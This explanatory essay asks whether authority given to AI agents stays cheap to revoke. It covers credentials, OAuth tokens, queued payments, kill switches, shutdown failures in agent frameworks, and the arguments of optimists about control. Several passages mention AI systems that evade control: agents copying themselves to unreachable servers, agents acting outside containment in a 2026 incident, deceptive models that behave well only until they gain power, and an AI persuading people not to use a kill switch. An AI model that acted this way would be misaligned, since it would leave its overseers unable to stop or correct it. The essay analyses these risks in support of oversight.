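# Whether authority delegated to AI systems stays cheap to revoke

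## What does it mean to give authority to an AI system and take it back?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act on someone's behalf, often over many steps. It may search a database, answer an email or pay a bill. To do this, it needs authority. Someone must give it the work, and the services it uses must accept its requests. Delegated authority means the permissions, tasks and decisions that a person or organization has handed to an AI system. Revocation means ending that authority so that the system can no longer act under it.

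A user may have the power to revoke an AI system's authority but be unable to bear the burden of doing so. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economic analysis of agents that work inside their users' online accounts, includes revocability in its definition of delegation. The user must be able to end the agent's access, but the definition doesn't cover how burdensome that would be. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation more broadly, as a sequence of decisions about who does which task that also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, set roles and boundaries, and give the parties grounds to trust each other. Splitting a job into smaller jobs is therefore not delegation by itself. The framework is a design proposal, so its account of revocation describes how systems should behave.

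### An agent that pays invoices

Take an invented company, Marlow Fittings, which sells plumbing parts and receives 60 invoices every working day from its vendors. ("Supplier" will mean only the company that provides the AI model under contract. Marlow is that supplier's customer.)

At first, Marlow's agent reads each invoice, copies the amount and due date into the accounts system, and compares them with the original order. A clerk checks the result and pays. After some months, Marlow lets the agent approve payments of up to $500 by itself, while the clerk handles the larger ones and reviews a list of the small ones every Friday. Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of arrangement graduated authority, in which agents that have earned little trust work under value caps and mandatory oversight, and agents with a good reputation work with minimal intervention. A year later, Marlow drops the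 cap. The agent now schedules all payments, settles payment dates with vendors by email, and passes some of the checking to a second agent. The clerk has moved to the sales team, and nobody has replaced her.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, distinguishes authority from permissions and grants. Authority is all the resources an agent may reach and all the effects it may produce. A permission covers one specific operation. A grant hands over part of the user's authority under stated conditions, such as "pay invoices under $500 that match an order". To act on a grant, the agent usually presents a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that proves it may use a service.

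The credential can permit more than the user granted. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person, while the system issues a credential that permits sending any mail. Marlow could easily have the same problem. Its $500 limit might exist only in its own software, while the bank's key permits payments of any size. If Marlow withdrew the grant by changing the agent's instructions, the key would still work.

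### Five things that someone can revoke

"Switching off the AI" could refer to at least five different acts at Marlow, and different people have the power to perform them.

| What ends | Who can end it | What may stay in place |
|---|---|---|
| A credential, such as the bank key | Marlow's administrators; the bank | The mailbox key; payments already with the bank |
| A running task, such as this afternoon's payments | The employee who started it; Marlow's administrators; the supplier, if it hosts the agent | The bank key; tomorrow's scheduled run; work passed to the second agent |
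| A model version | The developer that made the model; Marlow, if the supplier offers another version | Every key and permission, now in the hands of the replacement model |
| The supplier's contract | Marlow; the supplier; a government that forbids the dealings | The bank key; the function, which another supplier's agent can take over |
| The whole function of paying invoices | Marlow's management; a government that reserves such work for people | Forgotten keys; fees for the rest of the contract |

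The leftovers in the right-hand column remain because the five things come from different sources. The bank issued the bank key, so ending the supplier's contract does not cancel it. For the same reason, Marlow can also lose its agent without deciding to. Zhang and Xu model three parties with separate interests (the user, the agent's provider and the platform that hosts the account) and show that a platform with full control can shut out automated access that the user wants. Marlow's bank is such a platform.

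*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, separates revoking an agent's access from permanently removing its identity. An agent whose access has been revoked may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other services, which South treats as a dormant threat. Full removal means deleting the agent's central identity, notifying every connected service, and clearing the agent from their access lists. Companies do this through a formal process, like the one for a departing employee. Consumers usually start it themselves by deleting the agent or withdrawing its permissions on a platform.

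Running tasks are hard to stop because the work spreads. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that before anyone stops an agent, it may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a later action, or launched a program that runs independently. Stopping the agent can even start a new task if a program is set to launch one when the agent's regular signal disappears.

Model versions change in two main ways. A rollback returns the service to an earlier version that is still available; a retirement withdraws a version permanently. Neither alters what Marlow has authorized, since Marlow gave its permissions to an account and whichever model runs behind that account can use them. Nor does a rollback necessarily remove what the newer model left behind. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that change as they work, counts a rollback as limited in scope unless the stored plans,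 permissions and downstream agents also pass checks. Suppose the newer model had saved a rule that one vendor's invoices need no matching order. The older model would then read that rule and follow it. (The survey presents its requirement as something earlier studies motivate and do not themselves prove.)

The function is different because only Marlow can give it back to a person, although a bank, a supplier or a government can each force the agent out of Marlow's accounts department. Public bodies may have less choice than companies about whether to give a function back to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that some decisions about a person's rights belong by statute to a particular officer, and that an automated output may not count as a decision if no authorized officer has adopted it.

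### Ending authority does not undo its use

Suppose the agent pays $480 to the wrong vendor at two o'clock and Marlow cancels the bank key at three. The agent can't make any more payments with that key, but the vendor still has the $480. Marlow has to ask for it back, get the bank to help, or sue.

Tomašev and colleagues define a task's reversibility as the degree to which people can undo its effects. They count drafting an email as reversible, and sending one, making a financial trade or deleting a database as irreversible. For irreversible tasks they want stricter "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for new authority. By this measure Marlow's first step was quite safe, because a misread invoice only produced a wrong entry in a table, which the clerk could correct. The move to small payments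 made irreversible mistakes possible, even though the sums were trivial.

How much a revocation can still prevent depends on how far an operation has got. Zhou and Zhang go through the cases:

- Cutting off a data source blocks future reading, but what the agent has already stored needs separate controls.
- Once the agent has submitted a request, cancelling its credential does not cancel the request, and the service carrying it out has to cooperate.
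- Nobody can recall information that a recipient already has.

They add a case in which nobody knows what happened. The agent sends a payment, the connection times out, and Marlow revokes the grant. The revocation blocks a second attempt, but Marlow still doesn't know whether the first one went through and has to treat the money as possibly spent until the bank answers. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) set out a method for proving that a withdrawn authority can produce no new effects, and they likewise state that such a proof does not amount to a rollback.

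Legal effects can also outlast a cancelled key. Marlow once wrote to its vendors telling them to agree payment dates with the agent. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) quotes the standard American definition, under which an agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes it may act for the principal (here, Marlow) and that belief is traceable to something the principal did. *Apparent Agency*, a jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, makes the principal liable for such acts as if it had authorized them, but only if the third party was harmed by relying on the appearance of authority and that appearance did not come from the agent alone. So if Marlow cancels the bank key but forgets the mailbox key and sends no second letter, a vendor who then accepts the agent's offer of early payment might have a claim.

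It is unclear how readily courts will apply this doctrine to software. But the risks that Blycha and colleagues list for government departments include being bound by what an agent does after the agent's authority is withdrawn. They also cite a 2024 Canadian ruling that rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

An AI system can also have lasting effects that are less formal than a debt. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that a decommissioned system may continue to shape decisions and habits, though people wrongly expect its influence to end at that point. Marlow's buyers, for example, might keep using the agent's ratings of vendor reliability for years. Revoking the agent's authority would not end this influence, which doesn't depend on that authority.

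Buyers can learn little from published descriptions of agents about which effects they could reverse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined public artifacts about agent systems, including some research papers, and found recovery or rollback clearly present in 2, partly present in 38, unclear in 20 and absent in 2. Many mentioned rollback without specifying what it could undo. The study warns against using these counts to measure how common the controls are, since makers may not publish every control their systems have.

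### The five steps of a revocation

Revocation cost is everything lost by revoking authority: the work of cutting access, the interrupted service and the replacement. To see where this cost arises, suppose Marlow's agent develops a fault and starts duplicating three $300 payments a day, so that the company overpays by $900 a day.

The detection lag is the time between the start of a problem and the moment someone able to revoke the agent's authority learns of it. When the agent only read invoices, the clerk would have caught each duplicate before paying. With small payments and a Friday review, the fault could run for a working week and cost $4,500. With no clerk, it might run until the accounts fail to balance. If that takes three weeks, Marlow loses $13,500 before anyone knows there is a problem. The fault causes this loss, not the revocation, but a company that relies on revocation for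 protection has to count it.

**Deciding.** Somebody with the authority to stop the agent must judge whether the fault justifies it and choose what to stop. If the warehouse uses the same agent to check deliveries, deleting the agent's identity would end that work too. *VERA* (2026), a technical proposal for workflows that several organizations share, requires a revocation to specify the exact delegation it withdraws, and to leave an agent active where someone else has independently authorized it. Marlow can be that precise only by knowing who authorized what, and may not have written that down. A day of meetings costs another $900 in duplicates.

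An administrator might take ten minutes to cut off an agent's access by cancelling its bank key. Tomašev and colleagues propose automating this step with circuit breakers that cancel an agent's active tokens along the whole chain of delegation when its behavior looks suspicious. But South calls revocation across such chains a largely unsolved problem.

Invoices keep arriving after revocation, so someone or something else has to process them. The people, model or procedure that takes over is the fallback. Where service must continue, *Safe AI Evaluation* requires a trusted replacement to take over before revocation. Marlow's 60 invoices a day take six hours at six minutes each. The clerk could do much of that work while she was still in the department. If Marlow has to hire someone and the search takes six weeks, 1,800 invoices pile up unless colleagues, who may never have done the job, step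 in. Tomašev and colleagues suggest naming a backup agent in the contract beforehand. They also note that switching in the middle of a task wastes resources, and that people who no longer do routine work lose the skill to take it over.

**Residual authority** is ability to act that survives a revocation, such as a queued job or a second credential. At Marlow it includes the mailbox key, the payments scheduled for next Tuesday and whatever the second agent is still doing. Dealing with it is mostly a matter of searching, and the amount of work depends on whether Marlow kept records. Blycha and colleagues propose that organizations record the time between when an agent's authority legally ends and when the agent actually stops, because an organization may later have to show when it acted.

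These steps can happen in a different order. A company facing a serious fraud would cut off access first and argue afterwards, accepting that it would lose the service.

### What "cheap" means

Revoking an AI agent's authority can be easy by one measure and ruinous by another, so it helps to consider four measures separately. Time runs from the first sign of trouble until the agent can no longer act and the work is continuing without it. Money covers staff hours, exit fees, the replacement and any unrecoverable losses. Lost service is the work that goes undone or is done badly in the meantime. The people needed are counted separately from their wages, because a company may have the budget for a clerk who knows its vendors and still not find one.

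A revocation is cheap when all four are small relative to what the organization can bear. At Marlow, cancelling the bank key takes ten minutes whether the agent pays small invoices or all of them. While the clerk was still paying the larger invoices, stopping the agent mainly took those ten minutes and some overtime. After she moved to sales, cancelling the key could leave vendors unpaid for six weeks.

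## Why do some people expect revocation to stay easy?

Marlow's trouble began when it moved its clerk to sales and did not replace her. A careful company could avoid that mistake, and some well-known computer scientists expect people to stay in control of AI systems without much difficulty. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and think staying in control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

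Some people who expect revocation to stay easy distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But they think a capable system leads to a loss of control only if it also gains power, and that people can prevent this. Being able to withdraw an agent's keys is one way to limit its power.

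Drexler (2019) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services that perform bounded tasks. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so managers can use its advice on strategy and still choose for themselves. They can also revise a long-term strategy as circumstances change, so adopting one doesn't have to commit them for the long term.

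Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said of AI, "It's still going to run on a data center somewhere with an off switch" (Fortune, 2023). He had made much the same point years earlier in a Facebook post that he marked as not entirely serious. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes him comparing an AI that takes over the world to a car with no brakes and an engine that nobody can turn off, which he said would take many stupid mistakes at once to build.

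None of these authors sets out an argument about revocation step by step. To get from their claims to the conclusion that delegated authority will stay cheap to revoke, one needs roughly five premises:

1. The AI's authority rests on things that people hold, namely keys, servers, contracts and model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves).
2. Cutting these off works quickly and completely.
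3. An adequate fallback exists.
4. Someone notices the need in time.
5. Whoever can cut off the AI is willing to do so.

### The comparison with dismissing an employee

*‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that LeCun expects people to have a boss-and-staff relationship with AI. If he is right, AI systems look like staff who are very easy to dismiss, since software has no notice period. Developers can also bring back an earlier version of a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025, which is impossible with an employee. Competing developers sell models through similar interfaces, so a customer may be able to send its requests to a rival without rebuilding everything around them. Marlow could even test the rival's model on last month's 1,200 invoices and compare the results with what it actually paid.

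The comparison leaves out how a notice period helps the employer. A departing clerk can finish her open cases, explain the odd arrangement with one vendor, and train her replacement. Marlow gets none of this from an agent that it stops in ten minutes, unless it had the agent's work documented beforehand. Stopping an agent that handles all the invoices is also more like losing a whole department at once than losing one clerk.

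### Do people hold what the AI depends on?

They plainly do for an agent like Marlow's, although the bank, the supplier and Marlow each control a different part. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, says that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it the computing power it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend limiting an agent's access from the start, following the security principle of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the access its task requires.

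An agent that kept running on machines its operator couldn't reach would count against the premise. Papernot's example is a computer worm, which copies itself from device to device, so defenders would have to interrupt every copy at the same time. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is at least a warning, since the agents acted outside the environment meant to contain them. In The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), security researcher Gary McGraw blames bad engineering of that environment and rejects talk of runaway AI. He may well be right, but the premise would then depend on good engineering, which nobody can take for granted.

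### Does cutting it off work quickly and completely?

A kill switch is a control meant to halt a running system at once. In an interview with Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, calls a local one "probably technically trivial." "You literally unplug a cable," he says. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley suggests building the control into data-center chips, each of which would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. An operator could then stop the system by withholding a message, without having to get a new command through. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor automatic circuit breakers, so that nobody has to be watching when a system crosses a safety threshold.

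These proposals make a good case that AI systems can be shut down quickly, but shutting them down completely is harder. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales whom RTL Today cites, sorts AI systems into three levels. He considers an emergency shutdown possible in theory and practice for a centralized system that its operator fully controls. He thinks it would be much harder to stop everything at the other two levels, where AI programs have permission to act on other software, files, machines or whole systems. Vermeer calls a global shutdown almost impossible.

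Marlow could check this premise in its bank's records. If the agent started a payment after Marlow cancelled its access, the revocation was incomplete, and if the agent's last action came long after the order to stop, the revocation was slow.

### Is there something to fall back on?

Drexler gives technical reasons to expect revocation to stay easy. If AI comes as separate services, developers can reuse stable, well-tested components and customers can choose among competing implementations. Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is economic, since organizations change slowly. They cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use came to only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. At that level of use, people were still doing nearly all the work and could easily have taken back the rest. The figures are two years old, though, and an average is a poor guide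 to a department like Marlow's, where the agent does everything.

Papernot expects the fallback to become a problem as institutions build AI into more of their work. Cutting off computing power would then stop legitimate work too, a loss he calls "enormous". Unplugging a server is quick and thorough because it stops everything on it, including the delivery checks that Marlow's warehouse needs. Cancelling one key keeps those checks running but may leave some of the delegated authority in place.

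Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that when many applications rely on one model, a flaw in that model exposes all of them. That shared reliance would also cause problems if the model had to be withdrawn, because all its customers would need a fallback at the same time.

A drill would test the premise better than a plan would. Marlow could switch its agent off on an ordinary day and count how many of that day's 60 invoices its staff process correctly by evening. If they process only ten, Marlow has no adequate fallback, even if its emergency manual describes one.

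### Will someone notice in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor think organizations will find most dangerous behavior before it matters, because a system has to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential ones. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign". Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, likewise expects to see new security risks coming long before they arrive. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who predicts that merely annoying machines will come well before belligerent ones.

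This is persuasive for faults that people can recognize when they see them, such as a robot stealing, but some of the examples in *AI as Normal Technology* are less reassuring. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Faults in social media recommendation algorithms are even harder to recognize. Narayanan and Kapoor say that researchers still dispute which social harms these algorithms cause, and that regulators have been slow to act.

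A system might also behave well only until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. Their case for gradual trust depends on these methods working, since passing minor tests is weak evidence of trustworthiness if a system behaves well only to pass them.

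A long delay in detecting a fault would be evidence against this premise, especially if the system had already passed the tests meant to reveal it. Finding the fault eventually isn't enough if the money is already gone, as with Marlow's duplicate payments.

### Will whoever holds the switch use it?

Drexler expects senior decision makers to keep their authority "unless forcibly dislodged", because giving up increasingly important decisions would bring growing risks and shrinking benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to discourage poor control: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their best example is self-driving cars. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. A regulator revoked its license, and they consider this a big part of why it fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which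 was notoriously lax about safety.

But people who have the authority to stop a system may still choose not to use it. Vermeer, who thinks a local switch is trivial to build, also says "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", since a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the operator at a competitive disadvantage. Nitzberg adds that people may have to decide before they have all the information. The Indian Express reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says most AI labs have ways to shut their systems down but thinks lawmakers may need to make such controls mandatory. According to TechSpot's *AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026), Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, says that labs which can't control their systems should shut down. His view of what labs should do gives little reason to expect that they would do it.

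Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks a superintelligent system could persuade the people in charge of a kill switch not to use it, according to Business Today's *A kill switch won’t save us from rogue AI*. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and they doubt that experiments in which subjects give up small sums settle the matter. Much of the disagreement depends on whether their prediction is right. Drexler's optimism doesn't depend on it, but people have little reason to switch off a system that pleases them, and he concedes that AI systems will have enormous scope to please people they harm.

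A single well-documented case would count against the premise if someone knew a system had a serious fault, could have stopped the system, and left it running because stopping it was inconvenient. It wouldn't show how common such cases are.

### How the conclusion can fail while people hold every key

Suppose people at Marlow hold every credential the agent uses, so the first premise is true. Marlow may still have forgotten that the second agent has its own mailbox key, which would then keep working. If Marlow remembers every key, it may have nobody else who can process invoices. If it has kept a trained clerk, the fault may still run for three weeks because no one reads the accounts. If an accountant spots the fault on the first day, the manager who promised savings from the agent may refuse to stop it. In each case a different premise fails, and revocation is slow, incomplete or expensive,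 or never happens.

The first premise can also be the only false one. An agent might have copied itself to a server that nobody at Marlow can reach, even though the company has an alert accountant, a spare clerk and a manager eager to stop it.

The argument works only if all five premises hold, which is a demanding condition. If each had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). The 90% figure is made up, and the premises are probably not independent. A manager with no fallback has more reason to delay, so if the third premise fails, the fifth is more likely to fail. This kind of dependence raises the chance that all five hold, but it also means that when one fails, others tend to fail with it.

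An optimist can reply that organizations can act to keep revocation easy. Narayanan and Kapoor offer their view partly as a prediction and partly as a prescription, and a company that follows the prescription can limit keys, monitor its agents and build in redundancy. That seems right to the extent that companies take these steps, so the argument depends on their conduct rather than on the technology.

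### Where the argument does not apply

The clearest exception is a model whose weights the developer has published. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own hardware, and the developer can't recall the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in passing that nobody can control the further spread of open-weight models, though they oppose banning such models. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, puts these models only months behind the most capable closed ones. Developers can't recall stolen or leaked weights either.

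Published weights can make revocation easier for a customer. If Marlow ran an open-weight model on its own server, it could switch off that copy at any time, and no supplier could withdraw it. The developer, however, loses the power to revoke the model. If someone found a dangerous flaw, the developer could publish a corrected version and ask people to install it, but anyone who preferred the old version could keep using it.

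Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Drexler's confidence is also limited. He expects people to keep control of strategy, but thinks competition will favor direct AI control where speed is decisive, as in missile defense and financial trading. A person could still switch such a system off, but couldn't do its work as fast.

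## Does cancelling a key or pressing stop end what an agent is doing?

Marlow's administrator can cancel the agent's bank key in ten minutes, after which the bank refuses it. This stops the agent's payments only if each payment requires that key when the money moves. Often a payment doesn't, because the agent has already handed the job to a queue, a timer or another agent.

### How an agent gets access

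The simplest credential is a long-lived key. The bank issues a string of characters, somebody at Marlow pastes it into the agent's settings, and the agent sends it with every request. The key works for anyone who has a copy until someone cancels it.

Many services use OAuth instead, a standard that lets software act on a person's account without knowing the password. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, explain how agents use it. At Marlow it would go like this:

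1. The finance manager signs in to an authorization server and agrees that the agent may read the invoice mailbox.
2. The server issues an access token, which records what she agreed to and how long the agreement lasts.
3. The agent presents the token to the mail service, which decides whether to allow the request.
4. When the token runs out, the agent exchanges another credential, the refresh token, for a new one.

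If an access token lasts an hour, a thief who copies it has at most an hour to use it. But an agent that also has a refresh token can keep getting new access tokens for months without anyone's approval. To cut the agent off, Marlow has to cancel the refresh token as well.

Marlow's agent also passes some of the checking to a second agent, which needs its own credentials. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a coding agent that hands a task to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf. Under OAuth this would take several nested tokens, and a token's contents don't change after the server issues it. If the finance manager later narrows what the invoice agent may do, the second agent may still hold a token with the old permissions. Ibrahim and Li propose checking the whole chain of delegation at each request, so that removing a link takes effect at the next check. They prove that their design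 keeps agents within the authority delegated to them, and measure its speed on synthetic data. Neither the proof nor the measurements show how well the design would work with a real company's half-documented permissions.

Zhou and Zhang survey other designs that would leave fewer stray credentials to find. Some tokens let an agent narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. In another design, a custodian program holds the credential instead of the agent, checks that the user has approved the operation, and carries it out. If a custodian held Marlow's bank key, the administrator could refuse both agents in one place.

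### What each kind of stop guarantees

An administrator who wants to end an agent's work can revoke its token, wait for the token to expire, cancel the task or shut down the program. Zhu and Wang compare what each measure establishes and find gaps in all of them. The table applies their comparison to Marlow.

| Measure | What it guarantees | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | The second agent uses its own token; a service relies on a check it made earlier; the bank completes a payment it has already accepted |
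| Expiry | The token stops working at a set time, provided the services' clocks agree | The agent renews the token; a job that started earlier runs on |
| Cancelling a task | The service has received the request, and may have tried to act on it | The task finishes anyway; tasks that it started continue |
| Ending the process | One program on one machine has stopped | Work continues in queues, on timers and on other companies' servers |

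The cautious wording of the cancellation row follows the standards. Developers often connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol and to other agents through the Agent2Agent protocol. Zhu and Wang point out that both protocols treat cancellation as cooperative, so a service can confirm a cancellation without guaranteeing that all the underlying work has stopped. They think this is reasonable because remote work may already have gone too far to call back.

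Expiry has one clear advantage over the other measures, which is that nobody has to remember anything. If Marlow forgets the second agent's token and that token lasts an hour without renewal, the access ends by itself. (Short-lived credentials have costs of their own.)

### The job already in the queue

Zhu and Wang construct a case in which an administrator does everything right and the agent's work still takes effect. Suppose Marlow pays its vendors through an outside payment service. On Monday morning, the agent asks the service to pay a vendor $480 on Tuesday. The service checks the agent's token, queues the payment and reserves the money. That afternoon, Marlow finds the duplicate-payment fault. The administrator cancels the task, gets a confirmation, revokes the token and sees that the agent's process has ended.

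On Tuesday a worker program at the payment service takes the job from the queue and pays the vendor. The program doesn't need the agent's token, because the service already checked it on Monday. All three signals the administrator saw were accurate, but she was still wrong to conclude that the agent could cause no more payments.

She might ask the payment service to shut down the worker. But suppose Marlow's warehouse uses the same worker to pay for deliveries, under authority unrelated to the invoice agent. Shutting the worker down would stop those legitimate payments, while leaving it running would let the invoice agent's job go through.

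Their remedy starts with a cut-off at the issuer. Every grant of authority has a version number. Once Marlow retires the current version, say version 7, nobody can issue or extend authority under it. This stops the agent from recruiting new helpers, but it doesn't stop Tuesday's payment, which is already in the queue.

The payment service therefore has to block these payments itself. It records that version 7 has ended, and just before it commits to any payment, it checks which version authorized the job. It refuses jobs that depend on version 7. Any payment it accepted before recording the end of version 7 still stands, but the service must produce a receipt for it so that Marlow knows exactly which payments went through.

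Messages between services need to be tracked separately. Marlow's invoicing system could report that it has nothing waiting to go out, then send a job a moment later. The payment service could report that nothing has come in just before the job arrives. Both reports would be true when made, but together they would wrongly suggest that no work was left. Zhu and Wang therefore number every message and require each one to end in an acceptance, a refusal or an expiry. Nobody may declare the shutdown complete until every message has one of these outcomes.

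The shared worker can continue a job only if the warehouse's authority is enough on its own, and the system must switch the job to that authority in a single recorded step. Just deleting the invoice agent's name from the job would not make that switch.

The procedure has three possible results: the old authority has ended, it has been shown to be still active, or its status is unknown. Zhu and Wang never let a long silence change the result from unknown to ended. This is sensible but could be frustrating, since one unresponsive service could keep the result unknown indefinitely.

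They tested a working version of this on 17 small cases. The most informative cases used the same kind of job, which a separate worker process had scheduled before anyone intervened. With cancellation alone, the job took effect in both cases, after the worker had confirmed the cancellation. With the cut-off but no barrier, it took effect in the one case they ran. With both in place, the system refused the job in both cases, as well as after a restart and when another process was working from out-of-date records. The remaining cases covered situations such as missing evidence and messages in transit. All 17 came out as expected, and a separately written checking program produced the same result each time. It also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

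This is good evidence that the barrier made the difference, because the job and the order of events were otherwise the same. It is weak evidence about real services, because everything ran locally, the "payments" were harmless records, and no bank or cloud provider took part. Zhu and Wang base their claims about revoking a token or ending a process on how the mechanisms work, not on measurements. They do not claim that every program is inactive after a completed shutdown, and their guarantee covers only services that take part. If a payment service offers no barrier and does not show what is in its queue, Marlow may be unable to tell whether a payment is still coming.

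### What happened when a researcher pressed stop

Most companies build agents with a framework, which is ready-made software that runs the agent's steps and offers controls for stopping them. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Khan used no AI model because he wanted to know how the frameworks behave regardless of the model's output. Each test ran a tiny program whose action added a line to a log, so he could see whether the action came before or after the stop. He decided what would count as a failure before running the tests.

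In all six frameworks he found a way for an action to take effect after the program that cancelled the run had been notified of the cancellation. In the five Python frameworks this happened when the tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that the framework couldn't interrupt. Three of these frameworks stopped cleanly when he wrote the tool in a style that regularly hands control back to the main program. The JavaScript version let the action through even when the tool was written that way. Two invoice agents with the same stop button could therefore behave differently because of how a programmer wrote one tool, and the person pressing the button would have no way of knowing.

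Time limits gave more varied results:

- In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft Agent Framework, the action could take effect after the program had reported that time was up. (For LangGraph's Python version and for Microsoft's framework, Khan had to set the limit from outside, because neither had one for a whole run.)
- CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished and the action had taken effect, so the caller waited past the deadline and got the action anyway.
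- LlamaIndex Workflows passed.
- OpenAI Agents SDK stopped interruptible tools on time and refused to put a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt.

The last two show that the failure is avoidable. OpenAI's solution is more instructive because programmers learn about the problem before anyone relies on the control.

Approval controls had a gap too. Five of the six frameworks can pause an agent until a person approves an action. In all five, another action scheduled alongside the approval request went ahead during the pause, so a rejection came too late to stop it. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph and found that all 577 actions in the same step as the request ran during the pause, while none of the 331 independent actions in later steps did. Marlow would be safe if its agent asked for approval in one step and paid in the next, but exposed if the agent scheduled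 other actions in the same step as the request.

Khan puts the likely damage from a failed cancellation at one action already in progress, which at Marlow might be a single payment. That seems right for a company that stops one agent, but less so for one that stops thousands. His tests show that the failures are possible but give little indication of how common they are. He also found 13 public incident reports, which support the cancellation failures and another fault in which a resumed agent repeats an action. The approval gap depends on a model requesting several actions together, and in a more natural set of customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time. A cancellation failure only requires someone to press stop while the wrong kind of tool is running.

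Khan also tested Temporal, a system that companies use to keep long jobs running through crashes, and found that a task could still take effect after it was cancelled. The same task stopped properly if it regularly reported back to Temporal, because Temporal sends notice of a cancellation in its replies to those reports. Marlow's programmers could write their payment tool to report back this way, but they would have to know it was necessary.

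Khan's own fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that has to admit every action before it reaches the outside world. After a cancellation, it admits nothing more from that run. It blocked every failure he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. Khan has an interest in showing that frameworks need such a gate, and his results come from a single-author preprint. But the idea is close to Zhu and Wang's barrier, and it has the same weakness. It can't stop an agent that can reach the bank by a route that avoids the gate.

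### Do organizations cancel the keys they should?

In the cases so far, the administrator has at least tried to revoke something. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers keys and passwords that programmers accidentally published on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code. The company finds these credentials by scanning public code. Of those it had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked when it retested them in January 2025. Over 64% still worked in January 2026, which means that fewer than one in ten of the credentials still working in 2025 had stopped working a year later.

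GitGuardian also reports that 66% of credentials leaked in 2023 still work, as do 70% of those leaked in 2024 and 77% of those leaked in 2025. If the years are comparable, people who cancel a leaked key tend to do it fairly soon, and most who haven't cancelled it within a year leave it active.

The company's explanation is that teams can't replace credentials "without risking production outages—so they don't." A key may sit in several code repositories, in the tools that build the software, and in outside vendors' systems. Cancelling it breaks whatever still uses an old copy. When malware collected credentials from 6,943 machines, GitGuardian found that each working credential appeared in about eight places on those machines, on average. Marlow's administrator can cancel the bank key in ten minutes but might need a week to find out what else would stop working.

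GitGuardian sells software for finding and managing leaked credentials, and its report ends with an offer of a free trial, so it benefits if readers are alarmed. The retest is straightforward, since a key either works or it doesn't. The explanation for why keys still work is less certain, because the retest can't show whether the owner feared an outage, forgot the key, missed the warning, or thought the key harmless. GitGuardian itself considers about 10% of working credentials low-impact. The figures also count credentials, not organizations, so some careless owners could account for many of them. They cover all kinds of software, although credentials for AI services are a growing part. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 of these in 2025, 81% more than the year before.

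Its joint work with Google suggests that inattention is part of the problem. The researchers traced leaked private keys to website certificates and sent more than 4,000 warning emails to 600 organizations, but fewer than 10% of the emails got a response. The certificates stayed valid until the researchers contacted the certificate authorities that had issued them.

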